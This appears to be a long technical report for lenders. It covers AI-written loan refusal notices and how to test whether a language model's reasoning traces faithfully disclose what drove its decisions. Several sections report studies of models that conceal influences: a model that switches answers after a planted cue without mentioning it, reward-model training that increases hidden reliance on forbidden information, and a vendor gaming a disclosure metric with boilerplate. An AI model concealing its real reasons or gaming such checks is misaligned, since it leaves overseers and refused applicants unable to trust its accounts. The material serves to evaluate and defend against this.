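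The proof has two parts. If the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons, that reason remains fully in place even when the applicant changes every cited fact, so the refusal stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts wins approval, the uncited facts must guarantee a refusal by themselves, so they contain a reason that the explanation doesn't cite at all. Arunkumar V presents the result as a restatement of a known one in formal logic and uses it to predict where explanations will fail.

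For the car loan, suppose each fact can take only this applicant's value or the reference applicant's. The score is then at most 45 with this applicant's debt ratio and at most 50 with this applicant's deposit, so each fact is enough by itself to cause a refusal. If a notice cites only one, the applicant could correct it and still be refused because of the other. This result depends on which values the lender treats as possible. Matching the second reference applicant's very large deposit would raise the score only to 52, but if a still larger deposit could raise it to 55, the debt ratio would no longer guarantee a refusal.

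A notice needs to give only one reason when all the reasons share a fact. Suppose one rule refuses people with high debts and a small deposit, and another refuses people with high debts and a new job. Someone refused under both rules can pass by reducing their debts, so a notice that states either rule in full is recourse-valid.

### Twenty models and seven rule systems

Arunkumar V tested language models on four rule systems that control access to documents and computer systems, and three that determine eligibility for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. A program could find every reason for every refusal. In six of the seven systems, citing a single reason was not enough in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them was enough.

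In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation included only the first reason, that the family's assets exceeded $100,000. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

The test used 420 cases, half of them with several reasons. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations. The standard prompt gave them the request, the decision and the full rules, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. On 200 explanations that Arunkumar V labelled by hand, this automated check gave the same verdict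 as the hand labels 95% of the time.

The main comparison used a correctness check, which tests whether an explanation cites a reason that the rules triggered. Arunkumar V measured its value with AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For the 11 smallest models, the correctness check's AUROC was 0.93 when a refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several. Across all 20 models, it was also 0.49 for refusals with several reasons.

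If a refusal has only one reason, citing it is enough for recourse, but if it has several, an explanation that cites one passes the correctness check even if it omits the others. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% omitted enough that a person who acted on them would still have been refused. The number of facts an explanation cited predicted whether it was enough for recourse better than the correctness check did, with an AUROC of 0.75.

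The share of recourse-valid explanations fell in every group of models as the number of reasons rose.

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small models | Same models, told to name every rule | 4 open models with reasoning on | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

On refusals with several reasons, reasoning before answering raised the four open models' scores from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But with four or more reasons, six of the nine models in the last two columns scored below 80%. Greater effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% on those cases and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points. Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so these figures are rough.

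### Judges and remedies

Many firms use a second language model to review explanations, and the result depends on what they ask it. Arunkumar V gave three models the case, the rules and an explanation. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). Asking whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts named and nothing else worked better. GPT-6 Luna's answers reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B's reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B's reached only 0.67. A lender therefore has to test its reviewing model against exact results before relying on it.

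Arunkumar V tried several remedies on three small models, using the refusals that had several reasons. The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Say exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that caused the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| Model receives the smallest change that works | 90% | 79% | 58% |
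| Model receives every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking for every rule helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%, but asking for advice had no effect. The small models also did better when they wrote to the applicant instead of for an audit log, mainly because the applicant prompt had no length limit. Computing the reasons first and giving them to the model worked best.

An explanation that cites every changeable fact will always be recourse-valid if any change can help, so Arunkumar V also measured the share of cited facts that belonged to a real reason. Asking for every rule lowered this share for 10 of the 11 small models.

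Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation can meet it by citing the right facts even if it recommends the wrong change to them. When explanations from the three small models were required to include a recommended change, more than 80% proposed something specific, but making exactly those changes reversed the decision for only 17% to 21% of all the explanations. Lenders that give advice in their notices should test that advice as written.

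### How much of this applies to credit

The logical result applies to any decision rule, and lenders often have fixed rules like those in the benefit systems. A lender may refuse everyone with a recorded bankruptcy. If an applicant has a bankruptcy and would also fail on the score, improving the score won't change the decision. The CFPB's official comments call such rules automatic-denial factors and require the lender to disclose the specific one it applied.

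Scoring models are less strict because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a single change would be enough to get a refused applicant approved. The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets, simplified so that a program could try every feasible change, and excluded impossible changes such as becoming younger. The table shows what refused applicants would have needed for approval.

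| Dataset | Model | One change | Several changes together | No change would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| Home equity credit | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German loans | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

The problem in the car-loan example is common in credit data, though less common than in the benefit rules. The share of refused applicants who needed several changes at once ranged from 7% to 37% across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

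Cheon and colleagues also checked lists of the four facts with the highest SHAP values. For the logistic regression on home equity credit, 77% of the lists contained no fact that could reverse the refusal by itself. This figure overstates how often the lists fail, because it counts a list as a failure even if changing two of its facts together would work. But 41.0% of the refused applicants could have reversed the refusal by changing one fact, and only 22.7% received a list that included such a fact, so nearly half of those who needed only one change weren't told about it.

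A notice can cite the right fact and still mislead the customer if it doesn't say whether that figure would need to rise or fall, which Regulation B doesn't require. One XGBoost model would have approved an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have passed at 66% but not at 55%. A lender that finds such cases should treat them as faults in the model before it considers the wording of the notice.

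The language models' success rates are less likely to carry over than the logic, because the models were given the full rules. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A loan agent that receives only the number 40 from its scoring tool similarly lacks the rules.

### Four reasons or all of them

The CFPB's official comment on Regulation B says that the regulation sets no specific number of reasons, but that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful". Lenders may still give more than four. Another comment forbids lenders that use a scoring system from leaving out any principal reason. The two comments don't conflict for the car loan, which has only two reasons.

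The duty to disclose principal reasons conflicts with the remark about four reasons when an applicant fails five separate rules that have no fact in common. If the lender lists only four reasons, an applicant who fixes just those problems will be refused again, even if the list is accurate. The lender should therefore give all five, because only the duty is binding. Arunkumar V suggests that explanations of eligibility decisions should name every reason or at least indicate that there are more.

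A short list can still work when reasons share facts, because changing one fact may remove several reasons. In the seven rule systems, refusals with four or more reasons required changing 4.5 facts on average. In an invented system whose reasons shared facts, the average was 2.2.

A lender can also choose the wrong facts for a short list. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that cites the factors with the largest Shapley values. In its example, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's formula splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons cites the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use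 alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either cited factor. If the card-use figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Suppose this applicant has to lose 6 points of risk to be approved. Correcting both cited factors would remove only 5.5, so the notice isn't recourse-valid. Correcting the card use and the missed payment would remove 7. Ranking factors by how much risk correcting each one alone would remove doesn't always solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are bad, correcting just one removes nothing, so both would rank last.

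Regulation B doesn't explicitly require recourse validity. A notice could meet the duty to give principal reasons and still not show the applicant how to get approved, particularly when a model has hundreds of inputs that each matter a little. But Congress wanted the notices to be useful. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 Senate report's expectation that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". In 2020, participants in a CFPB event on electronic notices proposed telling applicants what they could do to improve their chances. A lender could do this in a separate line, without lengthening the list of principal reasons, by giving one combination of changes that the scoring model would have accepted.

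### Language models as writers of refusal notices

A language model can wrongly describe reasons that software has computed correctly. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used five models to turn SHAP values into letters for people who had received an unfavourable decision. They took 100 refused applicants from one of their four datasets, which contained German loan applications from the 1970s. Each prompt included the applicant's details, the three facts with the largest SHAP values, and whether each fact had helped or hurt the application. The table shows how often the letters to loan applicants were correct on three points.

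| Model | Value of the fact | Whether it helped or hurt | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Most errors about direction were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In 86% of them, the letter presented a fact that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. The opposite sounds more plausible, and the weaker models often wrote that instead. An applicant who opened an account in response could end up with a worse score. Such a letter would also break Regulation B's requirement to accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

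These errors affected some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini listed checking-account status as the most important factor regardless of the SHAP values. This was the true top factor for fewer women than men, so the model was right for 65% of women and 90% of men. Hiding an applicant's sex from the model doesn't prevent such errors, because they come from the other facts in the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind between groups.

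Lenders can remove one source of error by giving the model only facts that hurt the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose the three largest values regardless of direction. As a result, many prompts included favourable facts, which need not be included in a refusal notice.

Restricting the prompt isn't enough. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model only the four main drivers of each credit decision and a few supporting details, and told it to use no numbers. In a case they audited, it reversed the direction of three of the four drivers. This was one case with phi-2, an old model with 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't indicate how often current models fail. Their recommendation to check the text after the model has written it is still sound. For a refusal notice, a program can extract each stated fact and its direction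 and compare them with the values the scoring model produced.

### Where the reasons come from

A lender can produce the sentence "your debts are too high and your deposit is too small" in two ways. It can use software to test the decision function and find which facts guarantee the refusal, then have a language model or a fixed template put those facts into words. Or it can give a language model the customer's file and the outcome and ask it to write an explanation. Both methods may produce the same sentence, but the first gives the lender a set of tested reasons to check the notice against.

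The action log can show which method an agent used. If the scoring tool returned reasons along with the score before the agent wrote the notice, the lender can compare those reasons with the ones in the notice. If the tool returned only the score of 40, the agent composed the reasons itself. For the car loan, the lender could have the tool return the debt ratio and the deposit as separate reasons and check that the notice mentions both. The lender could then rescore the application with both at the reference level to confirm that the score reaches 60.

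When the language model made the decision itself, the lender can't derive the reasons from code. It can still test the notice by removing a cited reason, such as an overdraft, from the case and rerunning it repeatedly. If the model refuses as often as before, clearing the overdraft would not have helped the applicant.

### What applicants understand

People who receive an explanation can't be relied on to notice what it omits. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this on 8,860 adults for *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrong, and earned money for correct answers. Some saw only the data available to the algorithm. Others also saw which facts it had used, and some of those saw its exact rule as well. The table shows how many spotted each error.

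| Error in the decision | Data only | Data and facts used | Data, facts used and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Knowing which facts the algorithm had used made people slightly better at catching wrong data but less likely to question a bad rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it made sense. Those participants were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. A lender that relies on customers' ratings of how helpful a notice is could therefore choose a worse one.

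The experiment used a simplified algorithm and hypothetical applicants, and it didn't measure what people would do next. Arunkumar V cites user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues in which lists of reasons helped people reverse a refusal as often as counterfactuals did, but each refusal had only one reason.

Arunkumar V asked six small language models, standing in for human readers, which facts they would change after a refusal with several reasons. After reading one reason, the models chose workable changes in 1% to 4% of trials. After reading every reason, they did so in 11% to 96%, depending on the model. These results are not evidence about people, but a lender could run the same test with customers by showing each one version of a notice, asking what they would change, and entering their answers into the scoring model.

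## Setting a pass mark when the measures disagree

No single faithfulness score can yet support a supervisor's pass mark, such as a rule that an agent's traces must disclose at least 80% of the planted cues that change its decisions. A firm can get very different scores from the same traces by changing the software that reads them, and nobody has a record of the model's true reasons that would show which score is right. Mayne and colleagues point out that Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A lender can still set a pass mark for a narrower claim if it fixes the procedure in advance and tests enough cases.

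### One set of traces, three disclosure rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, went back to the 10,276 traces from the earlier planted-cue study, in which 12 models had switched to the answer that a cue suggested. Three classifiers read the same traces:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- A combined system ran the keyword search, then sent the traces without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote.
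- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer.

The overall disclosure rate was 74.4% by keyword search, 82.6% by the combined system and 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4. For individual models, the rates from the combined system and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Keyword search | Combined system (rank) | Claude Sonnet 4 (rank) |
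|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

With a pass mark of 80%, seven of the 12 models would pass under the combined system, five under the keyword search and three under Claude Sonnet 4. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale would pass under all three. A rule that didn't name the classifier would let a vendor choose the one that gave its model the highest score.

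The size of the gap depends on the cue. When the cue was an expert's opinion, the combined system found disclosure in 97.3% of traces and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. They gave the same verdict on 56.5% of these traces, but two classifiers with those rates would agree on 53.7% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa here is 0.028 ÷ 0.463, or 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the cue about an automated grader, kappa was 0.42 and the two rates differed by only 2.9 points.

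Much of the disagreement comes from traces that mention the cue but present the answer as independent of it. In Young's example, a model notes that the professor suggested answer B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but the strict one suits a lender better. In all these cases, the model gave a different answer without the cue, so its claim to have reached the answer independently is doubtful and shouldn't count as disclosure.

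Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes the more lenient classifier. When the cue was a set of tags around the question, it counted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the tags and found more disclosure than the combined system did. Across all cues, the two classifiers agreed that there was disclosure in 62.7% of traces, and at least one found it in 89.6%.

Collecting more traces wouldn't close the 12.9-point gap between the two classifiers' rates. With more than 10,000 traces, sampling error is already less than one point either way for each classifier. Some of the gap may come from how much text the classifiers received. The three voting models received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 received up to 8,000, with the middle cut out of longer traces, according to Young's earlier paper. A lender can easily afford a second classifier, since running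 Claude Sonnet 4 on the whole set cost $48.99.

People often cite published figures without naming the classifier that produced them. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, cite Young's range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models this way. Under the combined system, the same models range from 37.1% to 98.9%.

### Why faithfulness scores differ

Two scores can differ because they are based on different test cases, judges (the people or software that interpret the results) or definitions of faithfulness. Without a known true explanation to compare them with, it is hard to tell which score is wrong.

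*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* addresses definitions. It rewrites eight published measures in a common form and shows that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is sufficiency, which tests whether the cited facts are enough to support the decision. Another is comprehensiveness, which tests whether the decision loses its support when the cited facts are removed. The car-loan notice, which cites only the debt ratio, passes one and fails the other if the lender applies them to the decision:

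- Sufficiency: the reference applicant with this applicant's debt ratio scores 45. That is still a refusal, so the notice passes.
- Comprehensiveness: this applicant with the reference debt ratio scores 50. That is also a refusal, so removing the cited fact doesn't change the decision, and the notice fails.

The two tests check different claims, so neither result is a measurement error. The lender has to justify its choice of test based on the explanation's form and purpose and the rules that govern it. If the purpose is to help the applicant get approved next time, comprehensiveness is the better guide.

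Test cases matter as much as definitions. Gema and colleagues found lower disclosure when the same cue came through a tool rather than the prompt, so a lender could raise its score by moving cues into the prompt. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which checks whether the behaviour implied by an explanation occurs, also warns that the tests may be easier for an explanation that describes a few simple behaviours than for one that describes a broad policy. For example, "The agent refuses applicants who have no income" could be right every time and still not explain a particular refusal. The study therefore reports both how informative each explanation is and how faithful it is.

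The choice of judge also affects tests that don't require anyone to interpret a trace. In prediction tests, the judge is the observer making the predictions. Stronger observers gain less from an explanation, so *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* avoids using the stronger commercial models as observers. A lender therefore can't compare prediction scores from two vendors that used different observers.

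### Expert labels in place of the truth

Researchers have tried using expert opinion to decide between measures. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from four language models and had experts label each as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared those labels with automated measures. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling unfaithful traces from faithful ones, based on 633 traces from two small open models. Guessing scores 0.5.

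| Measure | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Step removal, a graded version of step dependence, did worse than guessing overall. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, whereas a justification built around a fixed answer fails. If so, requiring high step dependence could favour such justifications over real solutions.

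The language model did better, but it was weakest where the answers were wrong. Knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the "unfaithful" label with a score of 0.70, but a lender can't use that signal on new applications because it has no answer key for them. This evidence suggests that the check would be least reliable on wrongful refusals, where a lender would need it most.

These results measure agreement with experts, who can't see inside the model either. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts plausibly knew which answers were correct, which could have influenced their labels. The labels also changed between versions. About 52% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers in an earlier version, compared with 69% in the version they analysed. For a time, the documentation also reversed the label codes, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the results for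 right and wrong answers. A lender that validates a judge against expert labels should record which release of the labels it used.

### Models with planted rules

A stronger approach is to build a model whose reasons the tester already knows. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models so that one explanation of an answer is faithful and another isn't. It then measures diagnosticity, which is how often a faithfulness measure scores the faithful explanation higher. According to a summary by Angdembay and colleagues, the paper found that prominent measures often fail to beat random baselines.

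A tester can also plant a rule in the prompt. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives models short medical notes and tells them to classify any note containing a code word, such as "saffron", as urgent whatever the symptoms. If a model follows the rule, the tester knows the correct explanation for its decision. The smallest model, with 421 million parameters, followed the rule in 0% of cases on one task and 7% on another. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed it in 85% to 96% of cases.

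A model whose answers usually match the rule may be following a slightly different one. When the code word was "velvet" and the note contained "velvetwood", which shouldn't have triggered the rule, models gave the right response only 28% to 31% of the time. In the other cases, an explanation that cited the rule as written would have been unfaithful, because the model was reacting to part of a longer word. The tester therefore has to find out by experiment which rule the model follows before judging explanations against it.

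Results from planted rules carry over only partly to working systems. Angdembay and colleagues produced artificial unfaithful traces in two ways. One was to give a model the right answer and tell it to write a convincing derivation. The other was to add a hint to a question the model had got wrong, and keep the trace if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to recognise each kind of trace, then tested the probes on the expert-labelled traces.

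The written-to-order traces were detectable in all seven models tested, but probes trained on them failed on the expert-labelled traces. Probes trained on the hint traces had some success (0.62 on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B), but the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on the same kind of mathematics problems, did no better than chance. The hint labels were also imperfect. When asked the same questions again without the hint, the models solved 59% of them, so chance may explain many of the switches.

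A planted rule is more useful to a lender for rejecting a measure than for approving one. A judge that misses a crude planted rule will probably miss subtler influences, but one that catches it may still miss a habit the agent picked up in training. The lender could instruct a test copy of its loan agent to refuse anyone whose bank statement shows a certain shop, confirm that the copy follows the rule by removing the shop from the statement, and count how often its judge flags traces that omit the real reason. The lender needs this detection rate for its sample-size calculation.

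### How many cases a pass mark needs

In the invented test of the colleague's note, the agent disclosed the note in 10 of the 40 decisions that changed. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, assuming that the 40 cases are a random sample:

*[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

With *p* = 0.25, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 14% to 40%. With 100 disclosures in 400 changed decisions, the rate would still be 25%, but the interval would narrow to between 21% and 29%. The lender would need about 2,000 applications to get 400 changed decisions, because the note changed only one decision in five.

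A pass mark should apply to the lower end of the interval, or a system could pass because of a lucky small sample. Suppose the lender requires a disclosure rate of at least 90%. With 40 changed decisions, all 40 traces would have to disclose the note, because with 39 disclosures the interval would start at 87%. With 400 changed decisions, 372 disclosures (93%) would be enough.

Some rules are easier to state as a maximum failure rate, such as the share of refusal notices that may misstate a principal reason. If 5% of all notices fail, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random notices is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5% at 59 notices. A lender that finds no failures in 59 random notices can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 notices without a failure.

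An agent that fails 2% of the time would usually fail this test despite meeting the standard, because it has a 30% chance of getting through 59 notices without a failure. The lender can allow one failure if it tests 93 notices, and more with larger samples, but it has to choose the sample size in advance. An agent with a 5% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing one round of 59, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds, so reporting only the successful round is weak evidence that the agent meets the standard.

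The judge's mistakes also affect the pass mark. If the judge caught only 85% of the failures in the planted-rule test, 59 clean results show that the true failure rate is below 5.9%, and the lender needs 69 clean results to bring the limit back to 5%. This optimistically assumes that real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones.

All these figures also hold only if the cases are independent. Fifty-nine versions of one applicant's file, each with a small change, might all pass for the same reason. Angdembay and colleagues had nearly four traces for each question, so they recalculated their judge's intervals, treating each question and its traces as one unit. The intervals hardly changed, but a lender's might widen considerably if many of its files are similar.

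### From accurate steps to accurate decisions

If errors are independent, an agent with 95% accuracy per step explains all ten steps of a decision accurately about 60% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Errors in a real agent are unlikely to be independent. If the agent misreads the credit report at step 1, its explanations of the debt ratio, the score and the refusal may all be wrong. The same 95% accuracy per step is compatible with a wide range of results for whole decisions:

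| How errors occur | Decisions with all ten steps explained accurately |
|---|---|
| All errors fall in the same 5% of decisions | 95% |
| A bad file spoils all ten steps in 4% of decisions, and other errors are independent | 86% |
| All errors are independent | 60% |
| No decision contains more than one error | 50% |

Clustered errors make the total look better, but they concentrate the harm on fewer applicants. In the second row, 4% of applicants get ten wrong explanations each. These applicants may have something in common, such as a foreign credit history that the agent can't read properly. The lender should check for a pattern like this before accepting the 86%.

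A lender can avoid guessing how step failures depend on each other by sampling whole decisions and counting a decision as failed if any of its steps fails. This needn't take more work. Showing that fewer than 0.5% of individual steps fail takes 598 steps with no failures, about as many as there are in 60 ten-step decisions. Checking 59 of those decisions with no failures takes about the same amount of reading and shows directly that fewer than 5% of decisions contain an error.

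### When the score becomes the target

A pass mark gives developers a reason to train for the score. Suppose a vendor trains a loan agent to end every trace with "I took all notes on the file into account". A keyword search would then give a disclosure rate of 100%, even though the training hadn't changed the agent's decisions or its knowledge of what caused them. The lender can detect this problem by also counting such statements in cases where the note made no difference. If the agent cites the note in 95% of the decisions it changed and 95% of those it didn't, the lender can't use the citation to tell whether the note influenced a decision.

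Training can also teach a model to hide an influence. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it towards the better ones. A reward model's score is based only on the text, so it can't show whether an explanation matches the process behind the answer. In one task, a small Llama model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers generated up to 16 responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

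| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Rise in stereotyped answers caused by naming the occupation | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Explanations that acknowledged the occupation | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The occupation's influence nearly tripled, while acknowledgement rose by only seven points. In a second task, the model had to solve mathematics problems without using the solutions printed in its prompt. Selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Selection didn't increase the model's reliance on the solutions in this task, but training on the reward model's preferences generally did. Across both tasks, this training increased reliance on the forbidden information in seven of eight comparisons, without a matching rise in acknowledgement.

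A lender could create the same incentive by accident if it tells an agent to ignore postcodes and its reviewers mark down every trace that mentions one. Training on those marks would reward the agent for using postcodes without saying so. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by rerunning each case without the forbidden information and telling the reward model whether the answer had changed. They tested small models on tasks designed to create the conflict, so the size of the effect in a loan agent is unknown.

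Sun found that optimising a model for one faithfulness measure didn't reliably improve its score on that measure or on a different kind of measure. A measure can also become less reliable as training proceeds. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which trains models to write more faithful traces, moves one family of measures to an appendix because they work less well on well-trained models, whose answers vary little. A lender should therefore keep at least one measure and one set of cases out of training, and ask its vendor which tests the developers used as training targets.

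### A form for reporting the result

Young recommends that researchers publish the classifier's full prompt, apply at least two classifiers to the same data, and report the range of results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* adds that evaluators should state which version of faithfulness they tested and why. The form below combines this advice with the statistics. Its right-hand column is an invented entry for the test of the colleague's note.

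| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | One sentence that the test could prove false, and why it matters | When a colleague's note changes a decision, the trace gives the note as a reason. Policy forbids using such notes. |
| Pass mark | The threshold and when the lender set it | Lower end of the 95% interval at 90% or more, set before testing |
| Procedure | How the cue reached the agent, and how many decisions change by chance | Note added to a database record. Rerunning without it turned 8 approvals into refusals. |
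| Judge and prompt | Each judge's version and full prompt, how much of the trace it read, and its detection rate | Language model with strict prompt (attached), whole trace, caught 17 of 20 planted failures. Keyword search as second judge. |
| Sample | Number of cases, how the lender chose them, and any earlier attempts | 200 applications drawn at random, 40 changed decisions, first attempt |
| Result and interval | One result for each judge | Strict judge: 10 of 40 (25%), interval 14% to 40%. Keyword search: 18 of 40 (45%), interval 31% to 60%. |
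| Results by type of case | Separate counts for groups that may differ | Strict judge: 9 of 30 borderline applications, 1 of 10 clear ones |
| Model version | Exact model, settings, instructions and tools | The version that answered, as recorded in the action log |
| Date of retest | The next date, and the changes that require an earlier test | In three months, or after any change to the model, instructions or tools |

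Both intervals lie entirely below 90%, so this agent fails under both judges and the lender doesn't have to decide which judge is right. If one judge passes an agent and the other fails it, the lender should record the result as undecided and have people read the traces on which the judges disagreed.

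## Choosing what to do when an explanation fails

A lender whose agent fails a test like the one with the colleague's note can't rely on the agent's account of its refusals. It could switch to a model that people can read, take the decision away from the language model, or give the agent less important work. It could also keep the agent and monitor its results more closely, have staff review its decisions, or rely on customers to challenge mistakes. Most firms will combine several of these measures. The lender can tell an applicant why it refused the loan only if the decision came from a readable model, a scoring model with tested reasons, or a person who decided afresh. The other options limit the harm from bad decisions but don't show what caused them.

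### Models that people can read

With an interpretable model, the rule that makes the decision also explains it. The four scores in the car-loan example would fit on a card. The score starts at 60, drops by 15 for this applicant's debt ratio and by 10 for the deposit, and rises by 5 if both apply. Anyone can work out the score of 40 and see that either problem alone would bring it below 55.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than opaque ones explained afterwards. A lender could replace the opaque model with an explanation that matched it in every case, but an explanation that doesn't match will be wrong for some applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin for the narrower point that tools such as SHAP and LIME can misdescribe a model. They suggest that supervisors could require interpretable models for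 critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanation tools for opaque ones.

A model becomes harder to read as it grows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a theory that people can understand only about seven rules at once. A decision tree with seven yes-or-no questions per applicant can contain 127 questions in total. An applicant could follow their own path through it, but a validator might struggle to understand the whole tree. A scorecard needs numerical inputs, so some other system or person must first turn a bank statement into figures. Readable rules can still be bad, but a validator can at least see one that penalises applicants for living in a certain postcode.

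### The price in accuracy

The main objection to interpretable models is that they predict less well, and the evidence on this is mixed. The European Banking Authority described this trade-off in 2023, but that same year Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute said that complex models don't always predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite both, along with a 2025 paper by Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues that proposes constraining a credit model's logic during training to make it both more accurate and easier to interpret.

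Choosing a simpler model over a complex one doesn't always mean giving up performance. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing non-AI model. In tests the new model didn't consistently do better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

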